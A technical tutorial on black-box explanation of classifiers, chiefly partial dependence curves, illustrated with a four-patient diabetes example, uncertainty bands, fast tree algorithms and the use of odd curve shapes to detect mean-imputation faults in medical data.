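# Explaining classifiers by varying their inputs: partial dependence curves and rule matrices

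## Explaining a classifier by varying its inputs: what is needed to start

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes. A hospital might use one to find patients at risk of diabetes. The program works from features, which are measured properties of a case, such as a patient's glucose level or age. In a data table with one row per patient, each feature is a column. Most classifiers compute a score from the features and compare it with a threshold to choose a label. If the threshold is 0.45, a patient who scores 0.5 is labeled "at risk" and a patient who scores 0.4 is labeled "not at risk".

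In machine learning, an algorithm derives the rule that leads from features to score. It does this from training data, a table of past cases whose true classes are known. The developers then check the resulting model on held-out data (also called test data), which the algorithm did not use. The rule is sometimes short enough to read, but often it consists of hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, and looking at those reveals very little about why a particular patient was classified as "at risk".

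An analyst can study such a model without examining its internals by changing the inputs, recording the outputs, and displaying the relation between them in a form people can understand. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) calls this the black box inspection problem. The task is to produce, from a model and a dataset, a picture or text that shows how the model behaves, or why it returns some predictions more often than others.

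### Four patients and three models

A small example shows why the choice of inputs matters. Suppose a hospital has records of four patients, with two features each: glucose and body mass index (BMI), which measures weight relative to height. Glucose above 130 counts as high, as does BMI above 30. Three classifiers are available.

- Model A starts at 0.1, adds 0.4 if glucose is high, and adds 0.3 if BMI is high.
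- Model B gives 0.8 if both are high and 0.1 otherwise.
- Model C gives 0.8 if BMI is high and 0.1 otherwise.

| Patient | Glucose | BMI | Model A | Model B | Model C | Label at threshold 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 22 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | not at risk |
| 2 | 110 | 24 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | not at risk |
| 3 | 150 | 31 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | at risk |
| 4 | 170 | 33 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | at risk |

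Each patient gets the same score, and so the same label, from all three models, but the models apply different criteria. In Model A, high glucose alone brings the score to 0.5, which is over the threshold, while high BMI alone brings it only to 0.4. Model A's label therefore depends only on glucose, although its score depends on both features. Model B's label depends on both features, and Model C's depends only on BMI. These differences can't be seen from the four records, because high glucose and high BMI always occur together in them.

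This situation is common in real data. Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Many different models often reach about the same error rate but differ in which features appear to matter. With 30 features, there are about 140,000 ways to pick five for a linear equation, and many of those equations usually fit within one percent of the best. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with roughly equal test error. A model's accuracy therefore doesn't show which criteria it applies. An auditor can't determine them from the training data either, because the same data can give rise to many models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, makes this point. The auditor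 needs access to the trained model itself.

### What black-box access allows

Black-box access means being able to submit inputs to a model and read its outputs without seeing its internal workings. A query is one input together with the output the model returns. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares black-box testing to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor who also has the model's weights can inspect every part of it. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator or an incident-response team that arrives after something has gone wrong. A company that deploys another firm's model typically has grey-box access, which covers logs, prompts and configuration. The model's owner has white-box access to the weights and training data.

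Two queries are enough to tell Models A, B and C apart. The analyst first invents a patient with glucose 150 and BMI 22. Only Model A outputs "at risk" for this patient, with a score of 0.5. The analyst then invents a patient with glucose 90 and BMI 31, for whom only Model C outputs "at risk". If the model outputs "at risk" for neither patient, it is Model B.

This works only if the analyst can choose the inputs. Guidotti and colleagues note that sometimes only a fixed set of past decisions is available, and they leave that problem aside because they found too little literature on it. An investigator who has only the four hospital records, and cannot query the model, cannot tell the three candidates apart.

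An analyst should also establish early on whether a system returns scores or only labels. Someone who sees only Model A's labels would miss BMI's effect of 0.3 on the score, because no change in BMI ever carries a patient across the threshold. The literature draws the boundary of "black-box" access in slightly different places. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count the probabilities that a neural network assigns to its possible outputs as grey-box information. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also ranks access to such probabilities above black-box access, but treats the ratings that a hiring algorithm gives to applicants as black-box output.

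### Displaying structure and displaying behaviour

In *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*, Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016) distinguish displays of a model's structure from displays of its behaviour. To show structure, the analyst draws the decision tree or prints the list of rules, which requires white-box access and a model whose parts mean something to a reader. A display of behaviour shows how the model's outputs relate to its inputs. It works the same way for a neural network, a decision tree or a spreadsheet formula, so an analyst can compare different kinds of models side by side.

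They make this separation because no type of model is interpretable in itself. Krause and colleagues ask how anyone could interpret hundreds or thousands of classification rules, although people usually consider such rules easy to interpret. Even a short formula can have consequences that are hard to see. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Lorenz system, a set of simple equations whose solutions are so complex that they defy intuition. Model A is a much smaller example. Its formula fits on one line, but a reader still has to add up the numbers to notice that BMI can never change the label.

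### Three ways to observe behaviour

Krause and colleagues distinguish three ways of observing a model's behaviour, which differ in how much of the input the analyst varies and displays at once.

In the narrowest, which they call "item(s) to outcome", the analyst picks or makes up individual cases and looks at what the model returns. *Interacting with Predictions* (Krause, Perer and Ng, 2016) presents a tool for this, Prospector, which displays one patient's features as a column of sliders and updates the predicted risk when the user drags one. For Patient 1 in Model A, raising glucose from 90 to 150 raises the score from 0.1 to 0.5 and changes the label, but this result may not hold for other patients. In Model B, the same change has no effect for Patient 1, whose BMI is low, while lowering Patient 3's glucose from 150 to 90 reduces the score from 0.8 to 0.1.

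"Single feature to outcome" means varying one feature across its range and showing how the output changes across many cases. The usual form is the partial dependence curve, which plots the model's average score at each value of the feature when every case is given that value. An analyst can draw one curve per feature and read a few dozen in an afternoon. The average can hide differences between cases, however. In Model B, the effect of glucose depends on BMI (an interaction), so the curve combines patients for whom glucose alone determines the output with patients for whom it makes no difference.

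The third way, "multiple features to outcome", displays many features and their values together. A grid with four cells describes Model A completely: 0.1 when neither feature is high, 0.4 for high BMI alone, 0.5 for high glucose alone, and 0.8 for both. But the grid doubles with every further two-valued feature, reaching 1,048,576 cells at twenty features, so displays of this kind have to summarise. Class Signatures, another tool by Krause and colleagues, groups cases that have similar features and the same predicted outcome. Other displays set out a list of rules as a matrix with one row per rule and one column per feature.

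The number of possible inputs is also the main practical limit on black-box work in general. Evaluators can't try them all, so, as Casper and colleagues stress, they use rules of thumb to choose relevant ones, and their choice influences the result.

### Where the inputs come from

Krause and colleagues list three sources of inputs, which an analyst may combine: training data, held-out data and simulated data.

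Training data shows the region in which the model had examples to learn from, and it is usually the largest set available. But a model may fit these cases more closely than new ones, so its scores on them can look more decisive than they will in use. Outsiders also often cannot get the training data. Held-out data is closer to the conditions of use, and because the true classes are on record, the analyst can also check whether the model is right. Held-out cases are therefore the natural choice for a question such as "which patients does this model get wrong, and what do they have in common?"

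Both sources consist of real cases, so the queries include no impossible patients. But features that are correlated in the world are also correlated in the queries, which can hide much of the classifier's behavior, as the four patients show.

Simulated data removes that restriction because the analyst can specify a case that matches no row in a table. Krause and colleagues found this source much less common than the other two and thought it particularly promising. It also lets an auditor test a system before its release, or under extreme conditions that have not yet occurred. The drawback is that some simulated cases are off-data points, combinations of values that rarely occur in the data. The patient with glucose 150 and BMI 22 is an off-data point relative to the four records. The model's prediction for that patient is a fact about the model, but no training example steered the learning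 algorithm toward the correct answer, and the prediction may have no practical consequence if such patients never come to the hospital.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes New York City's rules for auditing automated hiring tools. The rules call for historical data from actual use and allow other test data, such as synthetic inputs, only where the historical data is insufficient for a statistically significant result. The published summary must then explain why the auditor did not use historical data and how the test data was produced. This practice is sensible outside hiring too, because different ways of constructing test data can lead to very different audit results.

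### Origins of the two main methods

Learning a readable model from another model's outputs goes back at least to the 1990s. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained neural network and builds a decision tree from its outputs. Ordinary tree-learning runs short of examples in the lower branches, because each split divides the data further. TREPAN can generate as many new cases as it needs there, and in the experiments it considered at least 1,000 cases before each split. On a dataset of 303 heart patients, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly and the extracted tree 81.8%, against 71.0% for a tree that the standard algorithm C4.5 learned directly from the data. The extracted tree is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates another. Its fidelity, the percentage of test cases to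 which it gave the same label as the network, was 94.1%. TREPAN draws the value of each feature separately, so it can easily produce off-data points when features are associated.

Friedman (2001) introduced partial dependence plots in *Greedy function approximation*, a paper mainly about gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. Friedman needed a way to interpret the resulting model and noted that the plots would also work for any "black box" method, including neural networks. Friedman wrote that a collection of such plots can seldom depict a model completely but often gives useful clues, especially when interactions among many features play little part.

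### Must accuracy and interpretability conflict?

Much of the interest in these methods comes from a belief that the most accurate models are the hardest to understand. Breiman argued that accuracy and simplicity conflict, partly by comparing single decision trees with random forests, in which many trees vote. The forest cut the error from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter recognition task and from 5.9% to 2.9% on a breast cancer dataset, but by only about one percentage point on a diabetes dataset. Breiman advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

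Krause and colleagues suggest that the conflict between accuracy and interpretability may be a false dichotomy. If people can interpret a model from its inputs and outputs, whatever produces them internally, then a hospital can keep its most accurate model and still interpret it. This argument is compatible with Breiman's error rates and close in practice to his own advice, but it disputes the inference that a model with complex internals is impossible to interpret. It therefore depends on how much people really learn from a display of the model's behaviour, and the paper offers little evidence on this. It describes two tools that Krause and colleagues helped to build, but does not measure whether users understood the models correctly. They say that they cannot definitively refute the conflict, call their examples "initial anecdotal evidence", and ask for user studies.

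Other researchers question the conflict between accuracy and interpretability by making the model itself simple. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes, which supports the case for using only interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, report a model that makes each prediction with an explicit linear formula and trails a leading black-box model by an average of only 1.1 percentage points across 386 evaluations. However, their model is only partly transparent, because a black-box model still selects the training cases used to fit each formula.

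An average is a poor guide to any one dataset. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven interpretable classification methods on 79 datasets and found no stable ranking and no reliable way to predict from a dataset's properties which method would do best. A team still choosing a model therefore has to measure the loss on its own data. An outside auditor usually cannot choose the model, because it is already in use, and may only be able to query it.

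## Computing and reading a partial dependence curve

Drawing a partial dependence curve requires only a set of cases and black-box access to the model. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) calls the method one of the most popular in the field.

Let f be the model, v a value of the feature under study, and X all the other features. The partial dependence at v is the expected score if the feature took the value v in every case while the other features varied as they do in the population:

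PD(v) = E( f(v, X) )

The expectation covers all cases, including those whose real value is far from v. At a glucose level of 150, it includes patients whose real glucose is 90. Nobody has data on the whole population, so the analyst estimates the expectation by averaging over n rows of data, where xᵢ stands for the other features of row i:

PD(v) ≈ ( f(v, x₁) + f(v, x₂) + … + f(v, xₙ) ) / n

The procedure has five steps.

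1. Choose a grid of values for the feature, such as glucose from 70 to 200 in steps of 10.
2. Copy the data table and write the first grid value into the glucose column of every row. Leave the other columns alone.
3. Submit all the altered rows to the model and record the scores.
4. Average the scores. This gives one point on the curve.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other grid values and plot the averages against the grid.

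An analyst who keeps the individual scores can plot an ICE curve for each row without running the classifier again. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves.

Each feature requires one query for every combination of row and grid point. With 1,000 rows and the 14 glucose values above, that makes 14,000 queries, and 20 such features take 280,000. If the system limits queries or charges for them, the analyst can use a random sample of the rows, though the average will be less precise.

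### The four patients again

The four hospital records are enough to work through the procedure by hand. The glucose grid has two values, low and high, and each patient keeps their own BMI.

| Patient (BMI) | A, low | A, high | B, low | B, high | C, low | C, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (22) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 (24) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 (31) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
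| 4 (33) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Average** | **0.25** | **0.65** | **0.10** | **0.45** | **0.45** | **0.45** |

Model A's curve rises from 0.25 to 0.65, Model B's rises from 0.10 to 0.45, and Model C's stays at 0.45. The curves differ because half of the queries are points outside the data, such as Patient 1 with high glucose. Such queries are also the method's main weakness.

At high glucose, Model B's curve reaches 0.45, the threshold for "at risk", but this is the average of two patients who score 0.1 and two who score 0.8. Comparing the curve with the threshold doesn't show how many patients change label. To find that out, the analyst applies the threshold to each score first and then averages the labels. As glucose rises, the share of patients labeled "at risk" goes from none to all in Model A, goes from none to half in Model B, and stays at half in Model C. An auditor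 who sees only labels can still draw a curve of these averages.

### What the curve recovers

In Model A, each feature makes its own separate contribution to the score. For any model of this additive kind, the partial dependence curve recovers the feature's contribution exactly, apart from a constant. Suppose the score is g(v) + h(X), where g depends only on the feature under study and h only on the others. Then

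PD(v) = E( g(v) + h(X) ) = g(v) + E( h(X) )

The last term doesn't depend on v, so it moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. In Model A, g is 0 for low glucose and 0.4 for high glucose. The rest of the formula is 0.1 for two of the four patients and 0.4 for the other two, so it averages 0.25. If another hospital had three patients with low BMI and one with high BMI, its curve for Model A would run from 0.175 to 0.575, still a rise of 0.4. The result holds even when the features are correlated, because the derivation doesn't depend on how they are related.

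Model B is not additive, so its curve depends on the rows. At the second hospital, the rise shrinks from 0.35 to 0.175 because high glucose changes the prediction for only one patient in four.

Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, give the corresponding result for products. If the score is g(v) × h(X), the curve is g(v) multiplied by the average of h. It keeps the shape of g but stretches or shrinks it, and if h averages zero, the curve is flat even though the feature matters. Their main test function shows an additive structure with one interaction:

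y = 10 sin(πx₀x₁) + 20(x₂ − 0.5)² + 10x₃ + 5x₄

The curve for x₂ is the parabola in the second term plus a constant. The features x₀ and x₁ share a term, so the analyst has to vary both together to recover that term.

Claes and colleagues also use partial dependence to train neural networks when engineers know what form the average effect of some features should take, but not how the other features act. The training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary prediction error and the squared gap between the network's partial dependence and the known form. If the engineers don't know the form's parameters, the training alternates between adjusting the network and adjusting the parameters.

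On the test function, the constrained networks predicted better than unconstrained ones with 300, 150 and 50 training cases, and their partial dependence was closer to the truth. The constraint worked best when it was applied at evenly spaced values, including in regions with few training cases. It also reduced the loss of accuracy when the test data included values of x₀ above 0.75 and the training data did not. The method is for regression, where a model predicts a quantity, and the experiments do not cover classifiers. If developers train a classifier this way, a plausible curve will mostly confirm that the training met its constraint. The constraint applies only to the average, so individual cases can still behave differently.

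### Choices that change the picture

**The grid.** Analysts usually space the grid points evenly or place them at quantiles, which divide the rows into groups of equal size. Even spacing on a skewed feature such as income puts many points in ranges that contain few people. Quantiles put the points where the cases are but leave wide gaps at the extremes, which the plot connects across with straight lines. For the four patients, a grid of the observed glucose values would show Model A's score rising gradually between 110 and 150, although the score jumps at 130.

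Either kind of grid can miss a narrow effect. *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) gives the example of a fraud model that has learned to rate users as more likely to be fraudulent if they leave their annual salary at the default of 60,000. Even a grid of 1,000 points might miss a spike at a single value. A quantile grid would include the spike if enough users had kept the default for one of the quantiles to fall on 60,000.

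The vertical axis can show a probability p or its log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Many classifiers, including logistic regression, add up contributions in log-odds and convert the total to a probability. For such an additive model, the log-odds curve recovers the feature's own term. The probability curve distorts that term because the conversion compresses differences near 0 and 1, but probabilities are easier to explain to a clinician.

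The analyst has to choose a scale, such as probability or log-odds, before averaging. At high glucose, Model B's average probability is 0.45, but averaging the log-odds of the same four scores and converting the result back to a probability gives 0.40. It helps to check which scale the software used. One example in *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, a guide for the Python library scikit-learn, prints averages that start at 2.466, which is too high to be a probability.

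The calculation never uses the true classes, so the choice between training and held-out rows usually matters less than it does for measuring accuracy, though held-out rows are the safer default. Drawing the rows from the right population matters more, because the same model can have a steep curve in one place and a shallow one in another, as the second hospital shows.

For a categorical feature such as blood group, the grid is the list of categories, and bars are better than a line because a line would suggest an order. Many models receive a category as several yes/no columns. The analyst then has to overwrite all of them together, or the query will describe a patient with two blood groups or none. If the model distinguishes more than two classes, each class needs its own curve.

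The analyst can also vary two features at once by overwriting both columns and plotting the averages as a surface or a heat map. With 20 values for each feature, the grid has 400 points, so 1,000 rows require 400,000 queries. The scikit-learn guide shows such a surface for a model that predicts bicycle rentals. Above 20 degrees Celsius, the prediction depends mainly on humidity, while at lower temperatures it depends on both temperature and humidity. Analysts rarely vary more than two features because readers can't take in more than two in one plot.

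A histogram of the feature's actual values should appear under the curve. Every point on the curve averages the same number of scores, however few patients have that value, so the line looks equally reliable everywhere. If only three patients in the table have glucose above 250, the model had little data to learn from there, and readers should give that part of the curve little weight. The histogram can't reveal unusual combinations of two values that are each common.

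### How much of the model one curve shows

Analysts usually draw these plots without asking how much of the model they show, as Szepannek and Lubke, in *How much do we see*, point out. Szepannek (2019), in *How Much Can We See?*, proposes a measure for this. It compares each row's real score with the height of the curve at that row's feature value:

1 − (mean squared gap between scores and curve) / (mean squared gap between scores and their overall average)

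A value of 1 means the curve reproduces every score, and a value of 0 means it does no better than a flat line at the average. For the four patients, the glucose curve has a value of 0.82 in Model A, 0.50 in Model B and 0 in Model C. A curve with a value below 1 can still be correct. Model A's curve gives the contribution of glucose exactly, and the rest of the variation in the scores comes from BMI.

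Szepannek applied the measure to a random forest that predicts house prices in Boston. The best single feature, the percentage of lower-status residents, reached 0.512, and the number of rooms reached 0.410. A surface with both features reached 0.759, and it took six features to pass 0.93, so a single curve is not enough to understand this model. There is no agreed threshold for a sufficient explanation, but the measure is easy to report alongside the plot because it needs only the model's scores and the finished curve.

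### Faster computation for tree ensembles

An analyst who can inspect the trees in a model made of decision trees can avoid most of the queries. Friedman's 2001 paper included a shortcut that sends the grid value down each tree. At a split on the feature under study, the program follows the branch that fits the value. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it.

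The scikit-learn library uses this shortcut by default when it plots tree models that support it. The rows the analyst supplies then determine only the grid, while the values of the other features come implicitly from the training data. An analyst who passes in data on held-out patients may therefore wrongly believe the curve describes them. According to the guide, the shortcut and the full calculation will probably disagree when features are correlated. The shortcut can also produce different curves for two trees that compute the same function. Wettenstein and colleagues credit this finding to earlier work by Liu and others.

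Newer algorithms compute the curve for tree models quickly and exactly. A row reaches a leaf only if it meets every condition on the path to it. For a glucose curve, the program can count once how many rows meet the path's conditions on the other features, then reuse that count for every glucose value. The work then grows with the number of rows plus the number of grid points, instead of with their product.

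Wettenstein and colleagues timed their algorithm, WOODELF++, against scikit-learn's full calculation and FastPD, an earlier exact method they adapted for the comparison. The model had 100 trees with up to six levels of splits, and the data had 472,432 transactions with 397 features. The times below are totals for all features on an ordinary processor.

| Task | scikit-learn | FastPD | WOODELF++ |
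|---|---|---|---|
| Curves with 5 grid values | 58.5 minutes | 99 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| Curves with 100 grid values | 19 hours (estimate) | 99 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
| Curves with a point at every split | 59.3 minutes | 98 seconds | 11.8 seconds |
| Surfaces for all pairs, 5 values per feature | 35 days (estimate) | 130 seconds | 19 seconds |

The method in the third row of the table solves the grid problem for tree models. The score of a tree ensemble changes only at the thresholds where some tree splits on the feature, so a curve with a point at each threshold captures every change. For the transaction amount, 66 such points gave the exact curve, while 100 evenly spaced intervals missed some of its jumps. All these methods require access to the trees, so an auditor with only black-box access can't use them.

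### How certain is the curve?

Molnar (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning*, compares methods like partial dependence to descriptive statistics and notes that they often lack a measure of uncertainty. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, set out to provide one. They treat the curve as an estimate of the true curve, which the same procedure would produce if applied to the real relation between features and outcome. The estimate can differ from the true curve because of which rows are averaged, which data the model was trained on, or systematic error in the learning algorithm.

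The error from the choice of rows is the easiest to estimate. At each grid point, the analyst divides the standard deviation of the n scores by the square root of n, then multiplies by a value from the t-distribution to get the half-width of a 95% confidence band. For Model A at low glucose, the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, so the band is 0.25 ± 0.28. At high glucose it is 0.65 ± 0.28. With only four rows, the bands are very wide and overlap.

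All four patients gain exactly 0.4 in Model A, so the size of the rise doesn't depend on which patients are in the table, and the overlap is no reason to doubt it. The band shows the uncertainty in the curve's height at each point separately. An analyst interested in a rise or fall should compute the difference for each row and put the confidence interval around the average difference.

To estimate the error that comes from the training data, the analyst trains the model m times on different samples of the data, draws a curve for each version from the rows left out of its training, and averages the curves. The spread between the curves indicates the size of this error. In practice the samples all come from one dataset and overlap, so the curves are too similar and the spread understates the error. Molnar and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the variance between the curves by 1/m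 + c instead of 1/m, where c is the number of test rows divided by the number of training rows. With 15 refits, each on 63.2% of the data, the correction makes the band about three times as wide.

They tested the bands on simulated data with linear models, single decision trees and random forests, repeating each experiment 10,000 times. A 95% band should contain its target in 95% of the repetitions, and it did when every refit used fresh data. With a single dataset and no correction, the bands contained the target only 33% to 59% of the time. The correction raised this to between 80% and 98%, so some of the bands were still too narrow.

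Increasing the number of refits beyond about 20 hardly narrowed the bands and made them miss the target more often, because the extra models contain no new information. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 refits.

Some models, such as Gaussian processes, estimate their own uncertainty, so an analyst can build a band from a single fit. In a separate simulation, such bands contained the true curve only 66% to 71% of the time for Gaussian processes and about 35% for linear models, because they left out the error from the choice of rows. Corrected bands from 15 refits contained it 95% to 97% of the time.

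In an example with 918 heart patients, a random forest's curve for age, in a variant designed for correlated features, had a bump around age 50. After 15 refits, the bump was smoother and the band wider, so part of the bump was probably due to chance in one training run. The general rise in risk with age remained.

Which band to report depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know how one deployed model behaves needs only the band for the choice of rows, and usually can't retrain the model. A researcher who wants to learn about heart disease needs the band from the refits. No band covers systematic error. If the true relation is curved and the algorithm can fit only straight lines, all 15 refits will produce the same wrong shape. Molnar and colleagues prove that the average curve is correct if the algorithm is right on average, but concede that this condition is hard to test.

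### Putting a curve into words

The correct reading of Model A's curve is that if we set every patient's glucose to a high value and left everything else as it is, the model's average score would be 0.65. This wording specifies what changes, what stays the same, and that the result is an average. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), writing for clinical researchers in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, recommend partial dependence to show how changing one variable affects predicted risk across patients, and other methods to explain why a particular patient received a prediction.

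The curve's value of 0.65 at high glucose is the average score when every patient's glucose is set to high. It is commonly misread as the average score of patients who have high glucose. The two patients who do both score 0.8, because they also have high BMI. The mistake is worse with Model C, where patients with high glucose score 0.8 and those with low glucose score 0.1, but the curve is flat because the model ignores glucose. The averages for actual patients include the effects of everything that accompanies high glucose, which the curve leaves out.

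The curve describes how the model's output responds to its input. People also mistake it for a fact about the world, such as "lowering glucose reduces the risk of diabetes", but the patient's body may respond quite differently from the model. Dassen warns in *PDP and Causal Interpretation* that inexperienced users are tempted to do this.

### How well people read the curves

There is little direct evidence on how accurately people read partial dependence curves. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, included the plots in a test of DashAI, a program for training models without writing code. Of the 20 participants, half of them experts, 90% successfully generated and analysed a partial dependence plot. The study then measured satisfaction and trust, but not whether participants could correctly say what a curve meant.

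There is better evidence for a close relative, the curves of a generalized additive model. Such a model adds up one curve per feature, and each curve matches the partial dependence curve apart from a constant, provided that both use the scale on which the model adds. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate how much mental effort reading such curves takes. They first gave their 83 recruits five questions about ordinary line graphs, unrelated to machine learning, and required a perfect score. Twenty-six people, nearly a third, failed.

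The remaining 57 participants rated 144 curves. The number of peaks and valleys explained 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) build on earlier findings that changes of direction slow readers down in *COGAM*. Their method smooths or straightens some of a model's curves, and they found this can lower the reader's effort without making the model less accurate. Someone plotting an existing model's curves can't do the same without hiding real behaviour, but can check whether the small wiggles still appear when the model is refitted before asking anyone to interpret them.

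An explanation that is easy to understand can still be misread. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation and tested what they understood and what they wrongly inferred. Partial dependence curves were not among the four, but a plot of the model's decision regions was. This plot and a chart of feature importance were the easiest to understand, but they also led people to draw more unsupported conclusions. The people who made these mistakes were more confident than those who recognised the limits. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limitations explicitly. For a partial dependence curve, the caption could include the full sentence about setting every patient's glucose to the same value, and add that individual patients may respond differently.

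## Using the shape of a curve to find faults in data and hidden associations

A learning algorithm reproduces the patterns in its training data, including those created by how people collected, coded and filled in the data. An odd shape in a partial dependence curve can therefore lead an analyst to a fault in the data or an influence that nobody recorded.

### A dip at the average glucose value

Krause and colleagues describe a model that predicts a disease from medical records. They expected its risk score to rise with glucose, but the partial dependence curve dipped at the average glucose value. The histogram under the curve showed that most patients had this value. Many patients had no glucose measurement, and whoever prepared the data had filled each gap with the average, a common step called mean imputation.

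To see how such a valley forms, suppose that 600 of 1,000 patients have no glucose measurement, and 5% of them develop diabetes. Another 40 patients have a measured value at the average, and 20% of them develop diabetes, as do 20% of patients slightly above or below it. After imputation, 640 patients share the average value, and 38 of them (30 + 8), or about 6%, develop diabetes. An algorithm that fits these data closely, as a decision tree can, will learn a risk of about 6% at the average and about 20% on either side. A logistic regression has to fit one smooth trend, so the 600 patients would lower its whole line and leave no visible valley.

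Krause and colleagues attribute the valley to the filled-in value being unrelated to the outcome, but that is probably only part of the reason. If measurements were missing by chance, the unmeasured patients would have the same average risk as everyone else, and a steadily rising curve would already pass near that risk at the average glucose value. A deep valley therefore suggests that the unmeasured patients were healthier, perhaps because doctors order the test mainly when they suspect a problem.

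*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicted the risk of death from intensive care records. One feature was the P/F ratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Low values are dangerous, and values around 1,000 are healthy. The predicted risk followed this pattern except for a sharp drop at about 323. Clinicians often skip the measurement if color returns quickly to a pinched fingertip, so 60% of the patients had no recorded ratio. The missing values had been filled in with the average of the recorded ones, 323.6, and the model had learned to treat that number as a sign of health.

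Testing accuracy is unlikely to reveal the fault, because the held-out data have usually gone through the same imputation and the low prediction is right for most patients at that value. But the model underestimates the risk for the few patients whose measured ratio is about 323.

### Confirming and repairing an imputation fault

A tall, isolated bar in the histogram is the quickest clue, because real laboratory values rarely pile up on one number. The analyst can compare the bar's position with the column's average. The two match under mean imputation, because filling gaps with the mean leaves the average unchanged. The curve's grid also has to include this value, or the plot may miss the valley.

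A stronger test is to fill in the missing values with a different number, such as 90, and refit the model. If the valley moves to 90, imputation caused it. An outside auditor can't refit the model but can query it at the average and at values close to the average, then ask the owner how many values were missing.

Chen and colleagues automated the search for such spikes. Their program measures how sharply the curve bends at each point, flags the most unusual 5% or so, and checks whether the feature's average is among them. On an evenly spaced grid, the bend at point k is proportional to

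f(k+1) − 2f(k) + f(k−1)

In the invented example this gives 0.20 − 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.28, compared with roughly zero where the curve is straight. The program flagged four of the 13 continuous features in the intensive care data, including heart rate, whose curve had a spike too small to notice by eye. The method was applied to additive models, but the same arithmetic works on a partial dependence curve.

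Developers usually fix this by separating the unmeasured patients from the measured ones. They can give missing values a code that no real measurement has, such as −1, or add a yes/no feature called a missing-value indicator. *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (2024) describes models with such an indicator. After the refit, the valley should disappear and the unmeasured patients should get their own score. To draw the new curve, the analyst has to set the indicator to "measured" in every row while changing the glucose value. Otherwise some queries will describe patients who both have and lack a glucose measurement.

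A separate code for missing values also helps to show whether they are missing by chance. If they are, patients with the code should have the same average risk as the whole population. Chen and colleagues turned this into a statistical test and tried it on simulated datasets with 30% of the ages removed. When the ages were missing by chance, their test raised a false alarm in 0.5% of the datasets, against 5.5% for Little's test, a standard method. When the gaps depended on other features, their test detected this in 89% of the datasets, and Little's test detected it in all of them.

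More elaborate imputation can do more damage. Chen and colleagues also filled the P/F gaps with MissForest, which predicts each missing value from the other features, and with a method that averages the most similar patients. Both inserted ratios well below 1,000, although the unmeasured patients were probably healthy. This lowered the predicted risk of truly ill patients across the range from 0 to 800. The damage was wider than with mean imputation, and harder to spot because a smooth curve can hide faulty data.

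The safest approach is to compare several ways of handling missing values. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a dementia risk score, used random imputation for its final model and included a sensitivity analysis that left missing values to CatBoost, which treated them as smaller than any observed value. The grid for such a model needs an extra point for "missing", because a plot of only the observed range would leave out the unmeasured patients.

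### A procedure for investigating odd shapes

The same approach works for other features and other faults.

1. Write down the expected shape and the reason for it before drawing the curve. This is best done by someone who knows the field.
2. Draw the curve over a histogram of the feature. Include the average, the median, zero, any codes for missing data, and round numbers at which people make decisions.
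3. Mark every departure from the expected shape, and count the rows near it.
4. Propose a cause, and work out what else would be true if it were right.
5. Check this in the original records, or change the data, refit the model and draw the curve again.

Step 1 is needed because people can easily explain a shape after they have seen it. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), clinicians estimated the risk of death for groups of patients, and the researchers compared these estimates with the observed death rates. They treated large gaps as likely signs that the clinicians had misjudged a group or that a hidden factor had changed its risk. The clinicians appeared to overestimate the danger of old age in some groups, so a surprising shape may mean that the expectation was wrong.

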